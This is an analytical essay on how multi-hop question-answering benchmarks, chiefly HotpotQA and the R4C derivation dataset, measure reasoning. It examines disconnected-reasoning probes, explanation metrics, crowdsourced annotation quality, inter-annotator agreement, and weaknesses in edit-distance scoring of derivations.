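
1. Divide the supporting facts into two groups, A and B, so that neither is empty and each fact is in exactly one group. This is a bipartition.
2. Give the model the full context minus group B. Record its answer, its confidence and the facts it cites.
3. Do the same with the full context minus group A.
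4. Combine the two outputs by a rule that involves no reasoning. For answers, keep the one with the higher confidence. For citations, pool the two sets.
5. Compare the result with the reference. If it is correct for at least one bipartition, the model meets the condition on that question.

A question with n supporting facts has 2^(n−1) − 1 bipartitions, so the Malfunkshun question, with five supporting sentences, has 15. The test must cover all of them because a model might connect two facts and find a third without connecting it to them, and only a division that keeps the connected pair together would reveal this. Trivedi and colleagues treated each gold paragraph as one fact in their experiments, which leaves a single bipartition, because they had found HotpotQA's sentence marks too noisy for building their altered data.

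On the Malfunkshun question, a model tested without the Mother Love Bone paragraph might answer "Malfunkshun" with a confidence of 0.8 and cite sentences 1 and 2. Without the *Return to Olympus* paragraph, it might answer "Seattle" with a confidence of 0.3 and cite sentences 4, 6 and 7. The combined output would have the right answer and all five supporting facts, and would earn a perfect joint score, even though the model could not have connected the two paragraphs in either run.

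### How much of a score the probe explains

The probe applies this test to a whole dataset. For each question, it takes the lower of the model's ordinary score and its combined score from the two runs, and counts that as obtainable by disconnected reasoning. If a model has an F1 of 1 on the full text and 0.67 on the combined runs, the probe attributes 0.67 to disconnected reasoning and the remaining 0.33 to connected reasoning.

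Models may do badly on shortened contexts just because they have never seen any. Trivedi and colleagues therefore report the average of three runs of the probe: with no extra training, after training on 1% of the probe data, and after training on 5%. The results hardly differed between runs.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. According to the probe, only 17.5 of those points came from connected reasoning, roughly the same as for the much weaker HotpotQA baseline. On a score that combines answers with supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of them came from connected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues also ran a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, like the single-paragraph reader of Min and colleagues. This version cannot connect information from different paragraphs, so its probe score should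 match its ordinary score, and the two were almost identical.

They then trained XLNet on the probe data to see how well a model can do when it specialises in finding each half of the evidence alone. It reached an F1 of 91.2 at naming the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 at naming the supporting sentences. The ordinary XLNet, which sees all ten paragraphs together, scores 83.9 on sentences. Seeing the two gold paragraphs together therefore added only about eight points, and a model can get most of a good sentence score without connecting any facts. This seems to me the most damaging result for sentence scores as a measure of reasoning.

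### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

A model that does not connect facts will not notice when one of them is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this to make HotpotQA harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. They replaced each question with three versions, which for the Malfunkshun question would be:

- the context without one distractor, which is sufficient;
- the context without the *Return to Olympus* paragraph, which is insufficient;
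- the context without the Mother Love Bone paragraph, which is insufficient.

All three versions have nine paragraphs, so the model can't identify the sufficient one by its length. It must label each version as sufficient or insufficient. If all three labels are correct, it receives its usual score for the answer and citations on the sufficient version. Otherwise it receives zero, so it can't earn credit by labeling every version sufficient.

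A model can still cheat by recognising each gold paragraph on its own and calling the context sufficient if it finds two. Trivedi and colleagues built a second probe for this by training XLNet to tell contexts with one gold paragraph from contexts with neither. XLNet's answer F1 by disconnected reasoning was 40.7 on the transformed data, against 59.8 on the original. The lower score is an improvement, but a model can still score fairly high without connecting the paragraphs.

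The transformation also lowered the score a model could get by disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's planted paragraphs did. On answers and supporting sentences together, XLNet could get 47 F1 this way with the planted paragraphs, 36 with the transformation, and 33 when Trivedi and colleagues applied both.

A model might do worse on the transformed data only because it has to be right three times. To rule this out, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question and removed a random distractor from each. Scores barely fell when a model had to respond correctly to all three copies.

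They also checked the labels by asking crowdworkers whether one gold paragraph and a random distractor were enough to answer the question. The crowdworkers said yes for only 2 of 115 questions. Min and colleagues had judged that about a third of bridge questions had redundant evidence or needed a single hop, so the crowdworkers were probably stricter and wanted every detail of the question confirmed. By that standard, the paragraph that names the founder of Kaiser Ventures is insufficient. A model that calls it sufficient gets no marks for the question, even though that judgement is reasonable.

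### What the probe cannot establish

The DiRe condition detects only one kind of bad reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues say they cannot define "meaningful synthesis" precisely, and that connecting facts is only a minimum requirement. A model could connect two facts in a nonsensical way, and the probe would still count this as connected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues also assume the context is an unordered set of facts. If order matters, as in a story, removing a passage may leave a gap that a model can learn to spot.

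The probe can also penalise a model for using background knowledge. Suppose a model has learned in training that Andrew Wood of Mother Love Bone died just before "Apple" came out. It reads the *Return to Olympus* paragraph, connects it with that fact, and answers correctly. Trivedi and colleagues concede that the probe would unfairly count this as disconnected reasoning. They expect the sufficiency test to reduce the problem, since a model that connects information has an advantage in judging whether the context is complete. Current models have memorised far more of Wikipedia than XLNet had, so the penalty would presumably be larger for them.

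The probe also measures what a model does with half the evidence, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may behave differently with all of it. I think this matters more than their conclusions suggest. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, people scored only about five points lower without one of the gold paragraphs. By the probe's arithmetic, connected reasoning could account for as little as five points of the human score. Yet people who have both paragraphs presumably do connect them, and guess only when they must. XLNet's 17.5 points are therefore better read as the part of its score that disconnected reasoning cannot explain. The other 54.4 points could have come from either connected or disconnected reasoning.

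### Whether the sentences help the person who reads them

Cited sentences could be a poor test of a model's reasoning and still help a user decide whether to believe its answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) also tested this. In its opening example, a model is asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The model correctly answers 900,000 km², but it cites an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi and omits the sentence that contains the answer. Its joint F1 is 0.5, although a user has no way to check the area it gave.

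If a model gives a wrong answer and cites exactly the sentences that led to that answer, its answer and citation scores may both be zero, but a user can see what went wrong.

Schuff and colleagues propose two scores that compare the citations with the model's own answer and need no human marks. The fact-removal score, FARM, is based on removing up to k sentences and asking the question again:

FARM(k) = share of answers that change without cited sentences / (1 + share that change without uncited sentences)

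The answer-location score, LocA, depends on whether the answer appears in the cited text:

LocA = answers inside cited sentences / (all answers + answers outside cited sentences)

For a 2019 model by Qi, Lin and colleagues, removing up to four cited sentences changed 77.06% of the answers, and removing up to four uncited ones changed 16.39%. FARM(4) is 0.7706 / 1.1639, or 0.66. The model's answer was inside a cited sentence for 67.48% of questions and outside for 11.55%, so LocA is 0.6748 / 1.1155, or 0.60. (The remaining answers were yes, no or taken from article titles.)

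They then built two variants of this model. "Select and Forget" chooses sentences and blanks out its internal representation of all the others before it answers. The "regularised" model is trained with an extra penalty that ties its answer to the sentences it chooses. Forty participants each judged 25 answers, all from one of the three models or all from the human annotations. They saw each answer with its cited sentences and decided whether the answer was correct. The last two rows of the table show how participants' judgements differed from those of participants who saw the original model's output.

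| | Original model | Select and Forget | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support F1 | 79.34 | 80.07 | 75.60 |
| Joint F1 | 52.51 | 50.71 | 49.66 |
| FARM(4) | 66.20 | 75.54 | 73.32 |
| LocA | 60.49 | 70.60 | 67.92 |
| Correct judgements by users | – | +9.17% | +10.79% |
| Wrong answers that users accepted | – | −9.25% | −6.43% |

The model with the highest joint F1 gave the answers that people judged worst. Schuff and colleagues conclude that F1 is unsuitable for measuring the quality of a model's explanations, and that the scores they propose predict users' behaviour better.

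The evidence for their own scores is weak, since three models can be ranked in only six ways and an irrelevant score would match the users' ranking one time in six. They also designed the two variants to strengthen the property that the new scores measure. A model can also exploit LocA by citing the whole context, because its answer will then always be inside the citations. The regularised model moved somewhat in this direction, as its support recall rose from 85.26 to 93.26 while its precision fell from 78.01 to 66.79.

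The case against F1 is better supported. In a later crowdsourcing study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) examined ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as a system that gives correct answers with random sentences. They found that the automatic scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of quality and became less informative the more researchers used them as targets.

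Nishida and colleagues dealt more directly with citations that play no part in the answer. In their system, one module extracts sentences and another receives only the question and those sentences. Its answer F1 was almost the same as that of a similar model that produces answers and citations side by side (72.9 against 72.8), but its support F1 was lower (79.8 against 85.0) because it cited more sentences than the annotators had marked. So the system whose answers demonstrably came from the text it cited scored lower on HotpotQA's support measure than the one without that guarantee. The answering module may still have ignored some of the sentences it received, a possibility that removal tests on current models address.

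### What sentence scores are still good for

Low recall remains a useful warning. If a system keeps missing the marked sentences, a person who checks its sources will often lack something needed to confirm the answer. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) uses the marks in this way to audit a small model that picks four sentences for a larger one to read. The test lengthened 300 HotpotQA contexts from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The share of marked sentences among the four fell from 0.755 to 0.689 when the added text came from other questions, and from 0.706 to 0.666 when it was an extension from Wikipedia. (Four choices cannot cover the five marked sentences of the Malfunkshun question, so a perfect selector would not always score 1.)

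The same audit reports how often the selection includes at least one marked sentence from each gold paragraph. For a question that really needs both paragraphs, this is a more sensible minimum than F1, since missing a whole paragraph is worse than missing a detail.

Marked sentences also let an evaluator test finding and answering separately. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) translated HotpotQA's questions and paragraphs into a mixture of 24 languages. Some models received only the marked sentences and had to answer the question, while another received all the paragraphs and had to select the sentences. When none of the gold paragraphs was in the question's language, answer F1 was 10 to 16 points lower than when some were, while the sentence selector lost only 1.71 points. The two groups contained different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap, but the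 systems evidently had more trouble using the evidence than finding it, which sentence scores alone would not have shown.

Finally, the marks are useful for training. Yang and colleagues' baseline had an answer F1 of 56.19 when they trained it on answers alone and 58.28 when they trained it on supporting facts as well. Better sentence selection could bring a larger gain, since the model's answer F1 rose to 66.98 when they gave it only the marked sentences to read.

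## Collecting derivations from annotators

R4C ("right for the right reasons reading comprehension") is a benchmark that asks a model for an answer and a derivation, and compares the derivation with ones that people wrote. Inoue and colleagues collected three reference derivations for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions and released them in 2020. Scores can be no more reliable than these references, so it matters who wrote them, what instructions the writers followed, and how the derivations were checked.

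### From sentences to steps

A derivation step consists of two noun phrases, the head entity and the tail entity, and a verb phrase for the relation between them. *機械読解システムの推論過程のベンチマークの構築* (2020), a Japanese paper by the same authors, gives this derivation for the Malfunkshun question. The last column shows the supporting sentence closest to each step.

| Step | Head | Relation | Tail | Sentence |
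|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malfunkshun | is | an alternative rock band | 1 |
| 2 | Andrew Wood | is lead singer of | Malfunkshun | 2 |
| 3 | Andrew Wood | died just before the release of | Apple | 7 |
| 4 | Andrew Wood | is a member of | Mother Love Bone | 6 |
| 5 | Malfunkshun | is former of | Mother Love Bone | 2 |

Step 1 includes sentence 1's description of the band but omits the album. A reader needs the album to identify "the band" in sentence 2, so whoever wrote step 2 used that fact without writing it down.

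Step 5 is in poor English, and no sentence states it directly. It seems to mean that a member of Mother Love Bone used to be in Malfunkshun, which follows from sentence 2. No step relies on sentence 4, although HotpotQA's annotator marked it as supporting.

### Sentences, triples or a fixed list of relations

Inoue and colleagues settled on these three-part steps, or triples, after trying ordinary sentences twice. In the first attempt, *A Crowdsourceable Protocol for Annotating Multi-Hop QA with Reasoning Steps* (2019), five workers judged and explained each of 2,000 statements made from WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset. In early trials, some workers typed random letters or pasted sentences from the instructions. Simple filters, such as one that rejected steps copied word for word from an article, cut the 10,000 responses to 6,324. In a small sample of the remaining explanations, 37% followed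 strictly from the articles, and 90% did if the reader could add a little common knowledge.

*RC-QED* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) extended the method to 12,000 questions. Each worker selected the relevant sentences and then shortened them. Shorter steps earned a higher on-screen score, which improved the worker's chance of a bonus. The resulting steps were about half as long as their source sentences. But in 45.3% of 294 judgements on three-step explanations, the judge found a step missing. In one explanation, the Finnish town of Kouvola is in the region of Kymenlaakso because Kouvola is in Helsinki, Helsinki is in Uusimaa, and Uusimaa borders Kymenlaakso. Inoue and colleagues suspect that workers find a longer chain harder to check while writing it. The bonus for brevity probably contributed too.

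Free text can express any kind of reasoning, including conditions and exceptions, but it is hard to check and compare. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) review 65 datasets of human explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and recommend a fixed structure wherever people's explanations already have one. They cite e-SNLI, whose creators listed 56 uninformative templates and rejected explanations that used them. The remaining explanations still largely followed 28 templates. Many HotpotQA questions seem to suit a fixed structure too, since answering them mostly means linking one named thing to another.

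At the other extreme, an annotator could choose each relation from a closed vocabulary. 2WikiMultiHopQA has something similar in its evidence triples, although these come from the Wikidata knowledge base rather than an annotator. A program can match such triples exactly, and they are easy to produce in bulk. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which uses the dataset for evaluation, puts its size at about 190,000 examples. But the reasoning can contain only relations that are in the vocabulary. An annotator would probably have to express "died just before the release of" as a date of death, a release date and a comparison between them.

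R4C's triples have fixed slots, which let a program score entities and relations separately and stop workers from pasting in a whole sentence. The wording within the slots is free, so three workers may write "is in", "is a town in" and "is located in" for the same relation. Facts with more than two parts fit the format badly and lead to relations such as "is former of". Derivations for comparison questions also leave out the last step. For the question whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the reference derivation includes that one is an American director and the other an American filmmaker, but not that their nationalities match. *JEMHopQA* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) later used the same kind of format for Japanese questions.

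### What the workers did

Each worker read the two gold paragraphs, with HotpotQA's supporting facts highlighted, and answered the question before writing a derivation. The answer options were the correct answer, three wrong ones drawn from article titles, and "none of the above". For each step of the derivation, the worker then clicked a sentence and entered the step's head, relation and tail. Below the text boxes, the interface suggested common prepositions and phrases that a program had extracted from the articles.

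The highlighting saved effort, but it also passed on the first annotator's choices. In the *Fade to Black* question, that annotator had not marked the sentence connecting the two games, so three workers who trusted the highlighting could all omit the same link.

The instructions include an example question about when Barack Obama's wife has her birthday. A good response has two steps: Barack Obama's wife is Michelle Obama, and Michelle Obama was born on January 17, 1964. A response with only the second step is unacceptable, because the connection between the two people is obvious to people but not to an AI. Putting "on January 17, 1964" in the tail is also unacceptable, because the preposition "on" belongs to the relation.

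After the trouble with careless workers in 2019, Inoue and colleagues relied on a qualification test. Only people who had completed at least 5,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate of 95% or more, could take it. The test used the same task and paid 15 cents a question. Inoue and colleagues picked 45 of the 256 test-takers by hand. According to the poster for the Japanese paper, this screening had a large effect.

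Three of these workers annotated each question, each earning 30 cents per question. The 6,000 questions therefore cost $5,400 before Mechanical Turk's fees, or about 39 cents for each derivation in the final set.

Forty-five people did 18,000 tasks, an average of 400 each. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that when a few people write many explanations, a model can learn the writers' habits. In one dataset of commonsense questions, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 questions, probably because of a single worker. R4C's screening makes such crude repetition unlikely, but a model trained on R4C's derivations could still score higher by imitating how these 45 people phrase a relation.

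### From 6,000 questions to 4,588

| | Training | Development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled from HotpotQA | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Questions with three usable derivations | 2,379 | 2,541 | 4,920 |
| Questions in the final set | 2,379 | 2,209 | 4,588 |
| Derivations in the final set | 7,137 | 6,627 | 13,764 |

Inoue and colleagues discarded every response with a wrong answer or "none of the above", and kept a question only if three derivations remained, so one discarded response was enough to remove a question. If each worker had failed 7% of the time, independently of the others, this rule would have removed about 20% of the questions (1 − 0.93³), close to the 20.7% removed from the training sample.

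The development questions then went through a second filter, in which judges decided whether each derivation was enough to recover the answer. The judges rejected 4.8% of the derivations, which led to the removal of 13% of the questions. This is about what one would expect if a single bad derivation could remove a question.

Together, the two filters removed 23.5% of the sample. Removing some of these questions was justified, since HotpotQA contains wrong reference answers and questions with no answer in the text. The first filter removed more of the training questions than of the development questions (20.7% against 15.3%), although Yang and colleagues had reserved the harder questions for development and testing. Faulty questions may therefore have been a bigger cause of removal than difficult ones.

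But the filters would also remove sound questions that people easily misread, and the second would remove sound questions whose reasoning doesn't fit into triples. The remaining questions are probably clearer and easier to explain than HotpotQA's as a whole, so a model's score on them may overstate its ability. We also can't estimate how often the format fails from the final development set, because the filters removed the failures.

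About 68% of the derivations have two steps. In the Japanese paper's count, from a slightly larger version of the set, another 23% have three steps, 7% have four and 2% have five or more. The Malfunkshun derivation is unusually long.

### Whether a reader can recover the answer

For the second filter, judges read a question and a derivation and rated whether they could answer the question from the derivation alone, choosing yes, likely or no. A majority of judges said yes for 95.2% of the 7,623 development derivations and for 96.0% of a sample from the training set, which did not go through this filter.

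The judges' agreement looks much worse. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.263 for the development set and 0.173 for the training sample. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low when nearly all the labels are the same, because chance alone would then produce very little disagreement.

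Suppose two judges rate 100 derivations yes or no. Both say yes to 94, both say no to 1, and they disagree about 5, so the observed disagreement is 0.05. Of their 200 labels, 193 are yes and 7 are no. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 193 × 7 / (200 × 199), or 0.068. Alpha is 1 − 0.05 / 0.068, or about 0.26, even though the judges agree on 95 of the 100 derivations. If they had disagreed about 5 but used yes and no equally often, the expected disagreement would be about 0.50 and alpha would be 0.90.

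The effect is common. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, the ratings for language and clarity had an alpha of 0.02 but scored 0.88 on another agreement measure that is less affected by lopsided labels.

R4C's alpha is therefore compatible with good derivations, but it does not show that the judges could pick out the bad ones. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) makes the general point that labels with little variation carry little information about reliability. In the worked example, six derivations were rejected by at least one judge, and the judges agreed about only one of them. Inoue and colleagues used such rejections to remove 332 development questions, so they may have removed some good questions and kept some bad derivations.

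The judges also came from the same 45 workers who had written the derivations, so they probably shared the writers' assumptions about what could be left unstated. They rated only whether they could answer the question. Asking them to write their answers and comparing these with HotpotQA's would have been a stricter test.

### Whether each step follows from its sentence

Two experts compared 50 steps with the sentences the workers had clicked, and both accepted 48 of them. With so few steps, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. In an earlier round, reported in the Japanese paper, both accepted 40 of 44, and the disputed cases were minor slips such as typing errors.

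The result also depends on how strictly one reads. In one published example, the director Adriana Trigiani "is from" Greenwich Village, but the article says she is based there. Most readers would let this pass, although someone can be based in a place without coming from it. Step 2 of the Malfunkshun derivation would also fail a strict test, because sentence 2 alone does not name the band.

### Minimal derivations and other valid ones

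A derivation is supposed to be minimal, but neither check tests this. A reader can still recover the answer from a derivation with a useless step, and that step may well follow from its sentence. One published example is about the number of seats in the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. The worker wrote that the team plays in the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, that this is an arena, and that it seats 3,677. The second step isn't needed to reach the answer.

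The step counts suggest that such padding is common. Yang and colleagues classed about a fifth of HotpotQA's training questions as mostly single-hop, and one fact should be enough to answer many of them. Yet the table in Inoue and colleagues' paper contains no derivation with fewer than two steps. The interface may have required two, or workers may have wanted to cover every detail in the question. Inoue and colleagues could have tested whether the derivations were minimal by deleting one step at a time and asking the judges again.

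The checks also don't show how many other derivations would be valid. For the Malfunkshun question, three steps seem to be enough: Wood died just before the release of "Apple", Wood was the singer of Malfunkshun, and Wood was later in Mother Love Bone. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a dataset with only one explanation per question can unfairly penalise a model for giving a different good one. R4C's three references reduce that risk. But the annotators who wrote them had passed the same screening and saw the same highlighted sentences, so the three are probably more alike than independent explanations would be.

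### Experts in place of crowdworkers

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018), an older corpus of explanations for school science questions, relied on training annotators instead of selecting them. Each annotator practiced for about 60 hours. An explanation then took 5 to 10 minutes to write and about 5 more to review, or about 280 to 420 hours for all 1,680 questions. The annotator checked each explanation twice and made the changes a second annotator suggested.

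These explanations are much more detailed than R4C's, averaging 6.3 facts against roughly 2.4 steps. Jansen and colleagues wanted them to require no more knowledge than a five-year-old has. To explain why thick bark helps a tree survive a forest fire, an annotator working at that level would state that a tree is a living thing and that protecting something means preventing harm. An R4C worker could leave such facts out, as the writer of the Derrickson derivation did.

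WorldTree lost 521 of its 2,201 questions, about the same share as R4C, but for a clearer reason. Those questions needed spatial, mathematical or other specialised knowledge that did not suit the format. WorldTree's facts come from a shared store of tables and not from passages supplied with the question, so it cannot test whether a model took a step from such a passage. It also has only one explanation per question, so a model that explains the bark correctly in another way would still be compared with that one. Jansen and colleagues explain that agreement between annotators is hard to measure when many explanations are correct and each can be worded in many ways, and they used the reviews to keep the explanations consistent.

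## Scoring a derivation against references

R4C scores a model's derivation by how closely it resembles the ones that people wrote. The metric compares steps as strings of characters and gives partial credit, since people phrase the same relation in different ways and requiring identical wording would be too strict. Inoue and colleagues used an automatic metric because they considered it too expensive and slow to have people judge each output.

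*A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023) observes that many metrics for structured outputs match parts of the output with parts of the reference, add up the scores of the matched pairs, and normalise the total. In R4C, the parts are derivation steps.

### How the metric works

To compare two phrases, the metric counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. This count is their edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. Dividing by the length of the longer phrase puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

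similarity = 1 − edit distance / characters in the longer phrase

Inoue and colleagues normalise the distance but don't say how. The calculations below assume that they divide it by the longer length, which is the usual method.

Three scorers turn these similarities into a score for a pair of steps:

entity score = (similarity of heads + similarity of tails) / 2

relation score = similarity of relations

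full score = (similarity of heads + of relations + of tails) / 3

With any one of these scorers, the metric then works as follows for each question:

1. Score every step of the output against every step of one reference derivation.
2. Pair the steps, using each at most once, so that the scores of the pairs have the highest possible total. This total is the alignment score.
3. Do the same for the other two references, and keep the reference with the highest alignment score.
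4. Divide the alignment score by the number of output steps to get precision, and by the number of steps in the chosen reference to get recall. F1 is their harmonic mean.

Step 2 requires considering all the pairs together. Suppose output step A scores 0.9 against the first reference step and 0.8 against the second, while output step B scores 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing A with its best match, the first reference step, leaves B with the second, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A with the second and B with the first gives 1.65. The official script, which Inoue and colleagues published with the data, uses an optimisation library to find the pairing with the highest total.

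In the paper's worked example, the output has three steps and the reference has five. The best pairing gives scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which sum to an alignment score of 1.9. Precision is 1.9 / 3, or 0.633, recall is 1.9 / 5, or 0.380, and F1 is 0.475. F1 can be calculated more quickly as twice the alignment score divided by the total number of steps in the two derivations, or 3.8 / 8.

### What people score

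To find out how well a competent person would do, Inoue and colleagues had qualified workers write new derivations for 100 development questions and scored them against one, two or all three references. The table also includes two simple programs, CORE and IE.

| | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Full precision | Full recall | Full F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one reference | 73.4 | 55.5 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
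| People, two references | 77.6 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| People, three references | 81.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| CORE | 62.1 | 47.5 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| IE | 16.6 | 19.9 | 11.4 | 52.3 | 16.5 |

Extra references raise scores most for relations, by 14.5 points compared with 8.0 for entities. Inoue and colleagues conclude that people vary more in how they word relations than in how they name entities.

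The full F1 of 69.0 for one reference is slightly too high to fit the paper's formulas. A pair's full score is two-thirds of its entity score plus one-third of its relation score. Against the same single reference, full F1 therefore cannot exceed two-thirds of 73.4 plus one-third of 55.5, which is 67.4. Perhaps each scorer used a different reference. If so, two more references may add about 8 points, rather than the 6.6 implied by the table.

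Scores can exceed 75.6, which Inoue and colleagues call the upper bound on this dataset. The second reference added 4.2 points and the third 2.4, so a fourth would probably have added more. A model that had learned these workers' habits of phrasing might also score higher than a careful person who writes differently. If the new derivations were mostly sound, people lost about a quarter of the marks because their wording and choice of steps differed from the references.

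The scores also depend on the string measure. In their earlier Japanese paper, 井之上 and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure from summarization research based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in order. On a slightly different version of the data, the full F1 was 83.0 for people, 61.5 for CORE and 27.2 for IE. The final metric gives the same ranking, but some of the gaps are very different. For relations alone, CORE led IE by about 5 points under ROUGE-L and by almost 28 under the final metric.

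### Whether derivations test a different skill

CORE takes one step from each supporting sentence. The head is the article's title, the relation is the sentence's main verb, and the tail is the first phrase after the verb that depends on it. For sentence 7 of the Malfunkshun example, which reports Andrew Wood's death, this rule produces a step beginning "Mother Love Bone died". IE uses Stanford OpenIE, a program that extracts relations from text, and outputs every relation it finds in the supporting sentences. Its precision is 11.4 and its recall is 52.3, so it writes roughly four or five times as many steps as the references contain.

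Inoue and colleagues argue that the gap between these programs and people shows that R4C tests something other than selecting supporting sentences. This is partly right. Both programs received the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators had marked and still scored only 55.4 and 16.5, so having the right sentences is evidently not enough to write a good derivation.

But much of the 20-point gap between CORE and people could come from ordinary sentence analysis rather than reasoning. CORE cannot choose its own head, work out whom a pronoun refers to, or leave out a sentence that the answer doesn't need. As described, neither program uses the question. A better test would be to train a model to extract steps from the same sentences without showing it the question. If that model scored about as well as people, writing an R4C derivation would require little reasoning beyond finding the sentences.

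A later experiment with a trained model leaves the matter open. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained one model to give answers, supporting sentences and triples. They used R4C's questions, with 3,671 for training and 917 for evaluation, and kept one of the three references for each question at random. The model had an F1 of about 91 for sentences but only 31 for triples, and it got the complete set of triples right for 6.4% of the questions. (These are ordinary EM and F1 scores, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.)

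This result is weaker evidence of a separate skill than it looks, because a low triple score on R4C can reflect a shortage of training data or an unsuitable output format as well as poor reasoning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same model had an F1 of about 93 for sentences and 77 for triples. It was almost equally good at finding sentences in both datasets, but its triple score was about 46 points lower on R4C. 2WikiMultiHopQA has 167,454 training questions and takes its relations from a fixed list, while R4C has far fewer questions and thousands of relations in free wording. The model also forms triples only from pairs of named entities, so it seems unable to produce a step such as "Malfunkshun is an alternative rock band".

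### Similar strings with different meanings

Edit distance measures spelling, which is a poor guide to meaning. The last column of this table gives the similarity of some short phrases.

| Reference | Output | Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| was born in | was not born in | opposite meanings | 0.73 |
| John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | son and father | 0.97 |
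| is located in | is in | same meaning | 0.38 |
| Andrew Wood | Wood | same person | 0.36 |

If the head and tail match exactly, the full scorer gives the step with "was not born in" 0.91 and the step with "is in" 0.79, so the contradiction scores higher than the paraphrase. This order does not depend on the choice of normalisation. Dividing by the combined length of the two phrases would change 0.73 to 0.85 and 0.38 to 0.56.

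The two earls come from a 2WikiMultiHopQA question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. To answer it, a reader has to distinguish three men with almost identical names. A metric that gives 0.97 for the wrong man barely tests whether the reader can do that.

These errors can add up to a high score for a false derivation. Suppose a model copies R4C's five-step Malfunkshun derivation but writes "Stone Gossard" wherever the reference has "Andrew Wood". Three steps now name the wrong man. The two names have a similarity of 0.23 because they share a few letters in the same order, so each of these steps gets a full score of (0.23 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.74. The other two steps get 1. The alignment score is 4.23 and F1 is 0.85, above the human average of 0.756. The relation scorer, which ignores names, gives the false derivation a 1.

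Suppose that another model writes only the three steps about Wood, which are all a reader needs. Even if they use the reference's exact words, they match only three of its five steps, so F1 is 6 / 8, or 0.75. This correct derivation therefore scores ten points lower than the long, false one. It might score higher against another reference, but the metric is supposed to reward minimal derivations.

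The metric can also reject a true statement because its entities are in the opposite order from the reference. "Malfunkshun had as its singer Andrew Wood" means the same as "Andrew Wood is lead singer of Malfunkshun", but the entity scorer compares heads with heads and tails with tails. The similarity of "Malfunkshun" and "Andrew Wood" is 0, so the step gets an entity score of 0 even though it names both entities correctly.

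### When a longer reference wins

R4C has three references so that a good derivation is more likely to match one. But the metric uses the reference with the highest alignment score, which is a total rather than an average. A longer reference has more steps that can add to this total, and its extra steps lower the output's score only after that reference has been selected.

Suppose a two-step output has an alignment score of 1.8 against a two-step reference and 1.9 against a four-step one.

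| | Alignment score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step reference | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Four-step reference | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.63 |

The metric keeps the four-step reference, because 1.9 is more than 1.8, and reports an F1 of 0.63. Without that reference, the same output would have scored 0.90. A two-step output compared with a four-step reference can score at most 0.67.

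The published human scores fit this rule. Adding references can never lower precision, because the number of output steps stays the same and the best alignment score can only rise, but it can lower recall. In the human test, going from one reference to three raised entity precision by 10.1 points, from 73.3 to 83.4, and recall by 6.0, from 75.1 to 81.1. This suggests that the metric often switched to longer references as more became available.

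The effect on a system's average score is probably modest. Most of R4C's derivations have two steps, so the three references for a question often have the same length, and the rule then makes no difference. An evaluator can easily fix the rule by computing F1 against each reference and keeping the highest, so that an extra reference never lowers a score.

### What the score leaves out

The model's answer doesn't affect its derivation score. A prediction file lists answers, cited sentences and derivations separately, and the R4C script scores only the derivations. A model could answer "Pearl Jam", write a perfect derivation for Malfunkshun, and still get full marks for the derivation. 2WikiMultiHopQA extends HotpotQA's joint score to triples, but this score also compares each part with its own reference, so it doesn't test whether the triples lead to the model's answer.

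The metric also does not give more weight to the steps that matter most. In the three-step derivation about the Lewiston Maineiacs' home arena, a reader needs only the first step, which names the arena, and the third, which gives its number of seats. A model that copies the first two steps omits the number the question asks for, but its F1 against this reference is 0.80, the same as that of a model that copies the first and third.

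Each step in the file also records the article and sentence it came from, but the formulas compare only the head, relation and tail, so a model can attribute a true step to the wrong sentence without lowering its score.

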